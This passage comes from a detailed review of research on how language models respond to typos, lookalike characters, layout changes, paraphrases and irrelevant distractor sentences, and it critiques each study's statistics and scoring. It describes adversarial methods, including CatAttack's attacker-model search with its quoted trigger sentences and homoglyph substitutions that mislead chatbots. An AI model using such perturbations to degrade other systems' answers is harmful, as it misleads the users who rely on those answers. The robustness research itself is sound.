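Some of the chosen edits arguably change the question. In one problem, "jerky" became "jer kg", which looks like a weight. Another question asked which of four things an objective should not be, and the option "Time-bound" became "Tie-bound", which a person could reasonably pick. The search selects edits that disrupt the model, even if they change the meaning, so the losses may overstate how badly models handle harmless typos.

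### What newer models do

GPT-4's losses were fairly small, so the problem might disappear as models improve. Zhu and colleagues tested this with random typos on four sets of questions: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physics) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues). They used 1,000 questions per set for the open-weight models and 100 per set for the OpenAI models. The table gives average accuracy when 10% of the words contain one wrong letter or one swap.

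| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Adding fillers such as "um" to the questions made almost no difference, so the models weren't simply reacting to any change in the text.

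The arithmetic results need some care because the typos could also change numbers. If a swap turns 48 into 84, a model that correctly solves the problem with 84 is marked wrong. Among problems that the open-weight models had solved on clean text, Zhu and colleagues found that the answer became wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. They take this as evidence that typos do most harm when they damage information that appears nowhere else in the question. That is true, but in many of these cases the edit also changed the correct answer. Changed numbers may explain why swaps did more harm than neighbouring-key typos on GSM8K, and less harm on BoolQ, for every model in the table.

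The losses on the other question sets are stronger evidence that typos still affect recent models, since few of those questions depend on an exact number. On PIQA, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's score from 95% to 79% with reasoning off.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse. Their evidence is that GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key errors with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off, but I put little weight on that comparison.

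The two scores on altered text differ by only 5.7 points, which is about the margin of error for two independent samples of 400 questions. On PIQA the order was reversed, and the score fell 8 points with reasoning on and 16 with it off. Samples of 100 can also give odd results. In a separate test where GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K problems without intermediate steps, its score rose from 42% on clean text to 50% with neighbouring-key errors. Even so, the results show that reasoning didn't remove the problem.

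The same model can give very different results in different experiments. In the main test, swaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a control experiment on 500 problems, swaps at the same rate lowered it only from 69.4% to 68.2%. The difference suggests that the choice of problems, the prompt or some other detail of the set-up strongly affects the results.

The control experiment was designed to separate the effect of split words from the effect of longer prompts. Neutral padding of the same length gave 66.2%, between the 64.2% for neighbouring-key errors and the higher result for swaps, although both kinds of typo split words equally often. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of a sample of GSM8K problems on clean text and 79% with swaps. Character confusions typical of scanning software split more words than the swaps did, yet the model still solved 91%.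 The amount of splitting is therefore a poor guide to how much performance drops.

The effect also depends on the questions. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as typos increased on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Small models score not far above guessing on GPQA, so typos can't lower their accuracy much.

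### When typos seemed to help

The LessWrong post reports a test of several Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, with typos added and extended thinking switched off. At a 16% typo rate, Opus's accuracy dropped by 9%, but that of Haiku, a smaller model, rose by 22%.

Their first guess was that harder-to-read text makes the model put in more effort. They rejected this idea because output length, their rough measure of effort, fell as typos increased. The rise in scores appeared in both Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not in small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. It also did not appear on two other benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, where typos lowered Haiku's scores.

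The grading program caused the rise. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the grader read only the last one. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the grader found correct code that it would otherwise have missed. Evaluating every block made the rise disappear.

This explanation is convincing because it accounts for why the rise appeared on only one benchmark, and because the rise disappeared once the grader was corrected. In the post's experiments, models were also mostly robust at typo rates up to the human level of about 3%, which suggests less fragility than Zhu and colleagues reported.

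### Lookalike characters

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". A reader may not notice when one replaces the other, but the tokenizer receives a different character. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, wanted to use homoglyphs to stop students from pasting homework into a chatbot.

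Replacing many characters wasn't enough to make the models fail. ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a well-known question about rational and irrational numbers even when nearly every character had changed and people would find it hard to read. When the researchers deleted "rational" from "a nonzero rational number", the models answered as though it were still there. This is probably because the question appears in textbooks and all over the web, so the models had seen it many times in training.

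The researchers then turned this familiarity against the models. They changed a detail of a textbook problem and wrote the new detail with a homoglyph that the models couldn't identify. One problem asks for a formula for this sum:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... + 1/2ⁿ

The researchers replaced the first 1 with a character that looks like a 7. ChatGPT replied that some symbols seemed to have displayed incorrectly, then assumed the standard series and solved that. The standard series sums to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, but the series as it appears to a reader sums to 4 − 1/2ⁿ. Replacing the 1 in every numerator was less effective. ChatGPT interpreted the character as π, factored it out, and did the rest of the working correctly.

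Alexander and colleagues report that this method made both ChatGPT and Gemini fail on all 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course. Causing a failure took an average of 1.54 attempts per question for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini, with about three changed characters per attempt. They tried Claude on only a few questions.

The researchers kept trying until each model failed, so the 100% figure isn't a normal failure rate. The minimum number of changed characters was zero, so at least one failure needed no homoglyph. Some of the failures were also fairly minor. In one problem, the task was to prove that 7x times y is irrational when x is a nonzero rational number and y is irrational. ChatGPT missed the disguised 7 and proved the result for x times y. But 7x is also a nonzero rational number, so substituting it for x makes the proof cover the altered problem.

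The experiment shows that a model may fill in an unreadable character from memory instead of asking what it is. This helps when a familiar question contains accidental errors, but it produces wrong answers when the question differs from the familiar one.

### Typos and tone in patient messages

Most of these tests have a single correct answer. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied medical advice, where a change in wording might affect what a model tells someone to do. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients with accompanying questions, which GPT-4 had generated, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They excluded cases where the patient's gender was medically relevant.

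The researchers altered each message in nine ways. A program added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalization. Llama-3-8B rewrote messages in an uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic) tone, and swapped or removed references to gender. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a 20-billion-parameter medical model, then answered the messages. Llama-3-8B classified each reply by whether it advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

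To account for random variation, the researchers ran the unedited messages several times and subtracted the changes that occurred between those runs. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Changed wrongly towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
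| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column relies on clinicians' judgements, which were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit ones. Typos changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but without a clear overall shift towards managing at home. Advice on the other two questions changed less often. But the shift towards less care was slightly larger for seeing a clinician than for managing at home, at 1.9 points with typos and about 4 with extra spaces. Overall accuracy still did not change. After adding extra spaces, the researchers found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

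The result for tone is less certain than the results for typos and spaces. Llama-3-8B's colourful rewrites were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and unlike a program that only adds spaces, a rewrite can change how serious a symptom sounds even when it keeps the medical facts.

In a second experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues used 1,333 diagnostic cases, some presented through conversations with a simulated patient. Typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format, and extra spaces lowered it by 6.7 to 9.1. Changing everything to lower case or swapping the patient's gender reduced accuracy by about as much. Such similar effects from such different edits are odd, and something else the altered runs had in common may have contributed.

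Simulation lets researchers change the writing while keeping the illness the same. With messages from real patients, the effect of poor spelling would be mixed with differences in health, age and education. But the study can't show how often real patients get worse advice, since it doesn't measure how they write, whether they follow the advice or whether a clinician checks it first. The models tested are also several generations old. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, which differ greatly from tasks such as judging how serious a case is. The researchers plan to repeat the work with people writing the alterations and assessing the replies.

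## Controlled experiments with wording and layout, and the dispute over scoring

### Early findings on layout

People can format the same prompt in different ways without making an error. One person writes "Passage:" above a text and another writes "PASSAGE", or one person numbers the answer options and another uses letters. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much such choices affected three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. They wrote rules for combining labels, separators, spacing and list markers into formats that all mean the same thing, and kept the instructions, worked examples and test questions unchanged.

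The spread for each task is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76 points. In a task that involved sorting short passages into four types of stereotype, Llama-2-7B got 4.3% right when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Guessing at random among four types would normally do much better than 4.3%, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

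The spread shows how much accuracy a user can lose by choosing an unlucky format. It can only grow as researchers try more formats, so it overstates the usual difference between two of them. Sclar and colleagues also tested single changes, such as a different separator, and their 2023 results already depended heavily on the scoring rule. Accuracy moved by at least 5 points for 24% of these changes when the grading program checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, but for only 11% when it compared the probabilities of the answer options.

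No format was good for every model. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B differed by at least 2 points with one format, switching to another reversed their order by at least 2 points 14% of the time. Successive small edits didn't steadily improve accuracy either. In chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, accuracy kept rising or kept falling about a third of the time, which is what random ordering would give.

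### Brittlebench

In March 2026 a group led by researchers at Meta published a much broader test, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), and revised it in October. They altered six sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

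The edits fall into four groups. Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, join or split words, or delete small words such as "of". Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt. Added context gives the model a persona or makes an emotional appeal. In the fourth group, GPT-4o rewrote the questions by changing the words, changing the sentence structure, or paraphrasing freely.

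The researchers count an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains all the information needed to find it. A language model acting as judge found only five failures in 2,400 samples. Most of the problems came from edits to small words that express logical relations. For example, splitting "greater than" can change a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between quantities ambiguous. Three experts checked a smaller sample of the riskiest edits and agreed with the judge 94% of the time.

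The table shows the loss in percentage points from the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks, when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
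| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The average losses are smaller than these worst cases. The six word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5's by 5.5. Paraphrases lowered their scores by 0.1 and 5.0 points, respectively. Word-level edits hurt every model, which fits the losses from typos in the MulTypo tests. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewording may have made some questions easier by putting them in more standard language.

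Strangely, every edit to the question's text lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's by only 0.2. Padding around the prompt had almost no effect on GPT-5's score on average. Such similar losses from such different edits might come from how the altered questions were run, and the paper doesn't offer an explanation specific to GPT-5.

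More edits usually lowered accuracy further. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos increased, but it fluctuated as the number of extra spaces or line breaks increased. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45 points, and the size of the drop depended on the order of the edits.

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit. A single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the order most, while spaces around punctuation changed it least.

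The 63% figure sounds worse than it is, because one swap between neighbours counts as a changed ranking and some of the models have very close scores. In the March results, three of them averaged 48.7%, 47.6% and 46.9%. A harmless edit that flips a few borderline answers in each direction would reorder such models too. The figure is a good reason not to choose between models on a difference of a point or two, but it doesn't mean that strong and weak models regularly change places.

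### Separating difficulty from form

Some of the variation in a model's results exists because some questions are harder than others. Brittlebench separates this from the variation that edits cause. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let pᵢ be the share of conditions in which the model answers question i correctly, and let p be its accuracy over all questions and conditions. For any single answer:

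Y − p = (pᵢ − p) + (Y − pᵢ)

Now square both sides and average over all the answers. The product of the two brackets drops out, because the deviations Y − pᵢ add up to zero within each question. Results that are all 0 or 1 with an average of pᵢ have a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so this remains:

total variance = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second from answers that change when only the form of the question changes. Brittleness is the second term divided by the total.

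Suppose a model answers two questions under four conditions each, scoring 1, 1, 1, 1 on the first and 1, 0, 1, 0 on the second. The averages are 1 and 0.5, and the overall accuracy is 0.75. The difficulty term is the average of 0.25² and 0.25², or 0.0625. The form term is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. The two terms add up to 0.1875, and brittleness is the form term's share of that total, or two thirds.

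By this measure, the form of the question accounts for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so any randomness in its answers counts as brittleness.

A reliable model can still have a high share. Suppose a model answers ten questions under four conditions and makes one mistake in the 40 answers. Its total variance is only 0.0244, but 0.0188 of that comes from the one question whose answer changed, so its brittleness is 77%. That is higher than in the first example, although this model is right 97.5% of the time. Readers therefore need to consider brittleness together with accuracy.

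The same caution applies to comparisons between benchmarks. Form accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, whereas difficulty dominated on the other four. Romanou and colleagues think this is because the models are similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness. That is plausible for MMLU, but small models do little better than guessing on GPQA, and guessing also produces high brittleness. If a model guessed afresh every time, all questions would be equally difficult for it, and nearly all the variance would be attributed to form.

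### The case against the scoring

Crude scoring can exaggerate these changes. Two papers from early 2024 had already raised this problem for log-likelihood scoring, which usually relies on only the first token of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) warned in *My Answer is C* that the most probable option at the first token may not be the one the model chooses in its full reply, since a reply can begin with a word like "Sure". Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Look at the Text* that when the first-token choice and the written answer disagree, the written answer is more robust to changes in the question.

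In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such scoring. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. They put each question into 12 templates that varied the instructions, option labels and required answer format. They scored the replies first with the usual automatic methods and then with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the reply.

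The difference was largest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, possibly a slip for 0.017, since 12 results with a range that wide can't have a standard deviation below about 0.035.) Guessing among four options would score 25%, so with the worst template, log-likelihood scoring failed to detect knowledge that the model showed in its written answers.

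Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test. On GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so rankings there still depended heavily on the template. The 0.90 reported for GPQA in the paper's main table includes the three commercial models.

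On MATH, a set of competition problems, automatic scoring gave results about as stable as the judge's, because it already simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equal. So the problem is crude scoring, which a good program can avoid.

The effect also appears in the generation of models that Sclar and colleagues studied. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to the judge raised average accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 0.141 to 0.018. Sclar and colleagues tested other versions of Llama 2 on different tasks, so this result doesn't directly explain theirs, but it makes failures of understanding a less likely explanation for their largest spreads.

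Model judges can also be swayed by meaningless text and by how their instructions are worded. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the same reply under two equivalent prompts on only 7 of 10 questions. But checking a reply against a known answer is easier than choosing the better of two replies. Hua and colleagues also had three students mark 600 answers per benchmark. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, though less closely on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories.

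By the students' marks, all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions (86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA). The standard deviations don't show this variation on individual questions. Stable accuracy is enough for comparing models, but a person who asks one question cares whether a different template would have changed the answer.

It is possible to put these results on Brittlebench's scale. Hua and colleagues report the agreement between templates as Fleiss' kappa (κ), a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When every result is simply right or wrong and there are n templates, it follows from the definitions that:

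brittleness = (1 − κ) × (n − 1) ÷ n

On ARC-Challenge κ was 0.765, so brittleness was 0.235 × 11/12, or about 22%. Brittleness ranged from 19% to 30% across the six benchmarks, three tested with Gemma-2 and three with GPT-4.1-mini. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only 50 questions, but they are close to Brittlebench's figure of more than a quarter for commercial models and well below its figure of half for most open-weight models. The two papers' findings about individual answers differ less than their conclusions suggest.

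### How much of Brittlebench the scoring explains

Hua and colleagues changed only the text around the question, so their results are most relevant to Brittlebench's padding and provide little evidence about typos or deleted words.

Brittlebench provides better evidence on word-level edits, because Romanou and colleagues changed their method between versions. In March they scored the open-weight models by log-likelihood. In October they let the models write out their reasoning and put a final letter inside a tag, and a program extracted the letter. The table compares the most damaging word-level edit under the two methods, again without worked examples.

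| Model | Clean, log-likelihood | Loss | Clean, written answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 5.5 | 81.5% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 4.8 | 78.5% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 4.2 | 75.7% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.4% | 7.3 | 66.4% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.2% | 7.2 | 64.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 6.4 | 43.5% | 9.4 |

Written answers raised the clean scores of the Qwen3 models by 27 to 30 points, which supports the complaint that log-likelihood scoring greatly understates models' knowledge. But the losses from damaged words didn't shrink. Relative to clean accuracy, they were 9% to 14% with log-likelihood scoring and 9% to 12% with written answers, apart from Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 22%. If the scoring method had caused the losses, they should have mostly disappeared with written answers, so this is strong evidence that damaged words make these models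 less accurate.

The padding results are much less convincing. In the October version, putting quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, which seems to be the source of the paper's headline loss of about 21%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the same model fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score around 20% to 25% on these benchmarks, and a model that had merely lost track of the question should not do much worse than that, so many of its replies probably contained no answer that the program could extract. Such replies fail to follow instructions, which would matter to a company whose software reads the tag, but they aren't evidence that quotation marks impair the model's knowledge of science.

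Similar doubts apply to the two benchmarks without answer options, which Romanou and colleagues ran on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits cut accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9% and from 47.6% to 1.8%, respectively. This was partly because the models copied split words into their code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which kept the logic intact but stopped the program from running. Spaces have a meaning in code that they don't have in prose, so splitting words is a questionable test of robustness there.

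On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.8% on the clean versions. Adding context to the prompt, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, raised its score to 65.6%. Such text seems unlikely to improve arithmetic that much. More likely, it changed how the model laid out its answers, and the grader recognised more of them. For Qwen3-32B, padding lowered the score from 65.1% to 20.5%. Romanou and colleagues attribute this drop to unstable reasoning, but the same grading problem could explain much of it.

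The set-up also limited the commercial models. They had to reply with a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Its clean score of 74.0% is below the 75.7% of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that could write out its reasoning at length. The drops in GPT-5's score in this test are therefore a poor guide to how much it would drop with normal reasoning.

Part of Claude Opus 4.5's loss may come from replies that the program couldn't read. In a separate experiment on whether written reasoning helps, the researchers left out every question for which they couldn't extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered Claude's score by 2.8 points without written reasoning, compared with an average of 5.1 for the same three edits in the main results. Unreadable replies may not explain the whole difference, because the experiment seems to pool all the questions, which gives large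 benchmarks like MMLU more weight.

The ranking results need recalculating. The October version repeats the 63% figure from March and matches the March rank correlations to four decimal places, even though the open-weight models' scores had changed a great deal. The 63% figure probably still describes log-likelihood scoring, the method Hua and colleagues found worst at keeping models in the same order.

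### Synonyms and sentence structure

Neither study compares vocabulary changes with grammar changes in much detail. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, February 2026) makes this comparison with 23 models, from the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 to Qwen3-235B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the lexical version, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser identified the parts of each main clause and Llama-3.3-70B rearranged them, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

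The models answered questions from MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. Each SQuAD answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. For AMEGA, the models wrote answers about 20 medical cases, and a model marked those answers against clinical guidelines. The losses below are averages over the 23 models.

| Benchmark | Synonyms | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
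| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract linguistic competence. The MMLU result is weaker support for this than it seems, because the rewording can remove the terms that a question tests. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option changes from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Llama made these substitutions despite instructions to keep technical terms. A psychology student might well hesitate over the new options too.

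On SQuAD, the researchers made Llama leave the answer phrase in the passage unchanged, and the gap between the effects of synonym and structural changes almost closed, as expected if damaged terms caused much of the loss on MMLU. The comparison also doesn't hold the amount of editing constant, because Llama could replace words throughout a question, while the structural version only rearranged main clauses. Models may well still be more sensitive to vocabulary than to structure, but this experiment exaggerates the difference.

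In the paper, larger models lost more points on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but tended to lose fewer on SQuAD and AMEGA. The smallest models already scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so their scores had almost no room to fall, which is a simpler explanation for the result than fragility in large models. Among higher-scoring models, GPT-OSS-120b fell by 9.7 points from 86.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B by 7.0 from 58.0%. Counting only the part of the score above 25%, the larger model lost 16% and the smaller one 21%.

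Model rankings stayed fairly stable. Kostić and colleagues measured them with Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models change order. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so the τ of 0.98 for synonyms on MMLU means that about 1% of them, or two or three pairs, swapped. The lowest τ, 0.87 for changed structure on SQuAD and AMEGA, means that about 16 pairs swapped. Brittlebench's rule would count even two or three swaps as a changed ranking.

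## Irrelevant sentences: automated searches, benchmarks and a re-test

Typos and synonyms alter the question itself, but researchers can also leave it unchanged and add a distractor, which is text that has no bearing on the correct answer. Jia and Liang did this in 2017 with their sentence about Jeff Dean. In principle, this makes it easy to preserve the question's meaning, but much of the disagreement is about whether the added text was really irrelevant, because people usually assume that a detail in a maths problem is there for a reason.

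### How CatAttack finds its triggers

CatAttack is an automated search for sentences that make models fail at mathematics. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used it to attack DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose long answers are slow and expensive to generate. They therefore ran most of the search on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that doesn't reason at length, and then tried the successful attacks on R1.

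In the search, an attacker model, GPT-4o, receives a problem and its correct answer. It adds words before or after the problem, criticises its own version, and revises it if the meaning has changed. V3 answers the new version, and a judge model compares that answer with the correct one. If V3 is right, the attacker reviews the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times per problem.

Rajeev and colleagues began with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong without any added text. The search made V3 fail on 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%. R1 then answered 114 of those 574 altered problems incorrectly. The researchers checked the 114 by hand and found that only 60% still meant the same as the original. In about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the researchers' own solution. That leaves about 55 real failures, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems.

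The 35% success rate on V3 is weaker evidence of the added words' effect than it seems, because the search had so many attempts. If V3 had a 2% chance of answering wrongly on each attempt, regardless of the added words, 20 attempts would produce at least one wrong answer on about 33% of the problems (1 − 0.98²⁰). Giving V3 the same number of attempts at the unaltered problems would have shown how many of the 574 failures the added words caused.

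From the checked failures, the researchers chose three triggers that can follow any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

Only the sentence about cats is clearly irrelevant to every problem. In one example, a shop costs $25,000 to open and $1,500 a month to run, and the owner recovers the opening cost in ten months. The monthly revenue is therefore $4,000, but when the savings advice was added, the model's answer changed to $4,625. That equals $1,500 + $2,500 ÷ 0.8, the revenue the owner would need if she set aside 20% of the profit. The model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem, which is understandable when the problem is about someone's earnings.

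The question about 175 suggests an answer, so it tests whether a model gives in to a suggestion as well as whether it ignores irrelevant text. GPT-4o's instructions for the search already included a similar example, "The answer is 4, right?", so the search didn't find this weakness unaided.

The paper's illustration of this trigger also contains a mistake. In the example, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. Three quarters of Bob's weight therefore equals three times Jim's, so Bob weighs four times as much as Jim, or 160 pounds. The paper shows the model's answer changing from 171.43 to 160, so either the two numbers are reversed or the model's answer improved.

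### What the threefold increase consists of

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three triggers on 225 new problems, with six runs of each version. They used R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The table gives the error rate with each trigger as a multiple of the rate without it. (The paper numbers the triggers in its results, and the rows here assume the same order as in its list of examples.)

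| Added text | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "around 175" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The sentence about cats, which gave the paper its title, had no effect on R1's error rate and raised the smaller model's by about a quarter. Rajeev and colleagues nevertheless state in the abstract that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The table wouldn't support this even if the triggers were in a different order, because no single trigger more than doubled the error rate.

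The abstract also gives the overall effect as an increase of more than 300%. For R1, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is three times the original rate and so an increase of 200%. That 4.5% counts a problem as a failure if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, so the altered problems had three chances to fail. Three independent attempts with an error rate of 1.5% each would produce at least one error this often:

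1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%

The same calculation for the smaller model, which had an error rate of about 2.8% without triggers, gives 8.2%, and the researchers observed 8.0%. The headline result is therefore about what one would expect if the triggers had no effect.

The comparison isn't exact, because a model's errors tend to fall on the same hard problems. Three attempts would therefore produce fewer failures than the formula gives, so part of the increase may be real. The results for single triggers are a fairer measure. One trigger multiplied the error rate by about 1.6 on average for R1 and 1.5 for the smaller model. But 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four, so a handful of unusual problems could have produced most of that increase.

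The researchers presented a later version at COLM, a conference on language models. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, this version used 1,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and found that some models became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* says the increase varied between the models, which included DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4.

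The 700% figure is hard to interpret without the models' original error rates. Collinear AI's published *CatAttack* code measures success as the multiplicative increase in the error rate, which can be very large for a model that rarely fails. For example, a rise from 0.5% to 4% is a 700% increase but adds only 3.5 errors per hundred answers, while a rise from 20% to 30% is only a 50% increase but adds ten.

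The triggers also made responses longer. The table shows how often the response to an altered problem exceeded the original's length by a given factor.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Rajeev and colleagues say in summary that response length doubles at least 16% of the time, which is true of the two DeepSeek models but not of OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. A reasoning model's responses to the same question also vary in length, and the figures don't subtract that variation, so some of the slowdown would have occurred without a trigger.

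One of the paper's examples shows how a trigger can make a response both long and wrong. Without the trigger, R1 used 2,346 tokens to solve a geometry problem, correctly finding that a side of a triangle was 61 units long. With the question about 175 added, it made an algebra mistake and got 94. It found that 94 didn't fit the problem, reread the wording, and settled on 175 because the problem "suggests" it, using 16,420 tokens in total. The algebra mistake had nothing to do with the number 175, but the trigger gave R1 a wrong answer to fall back on.

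### GSM-NoOp

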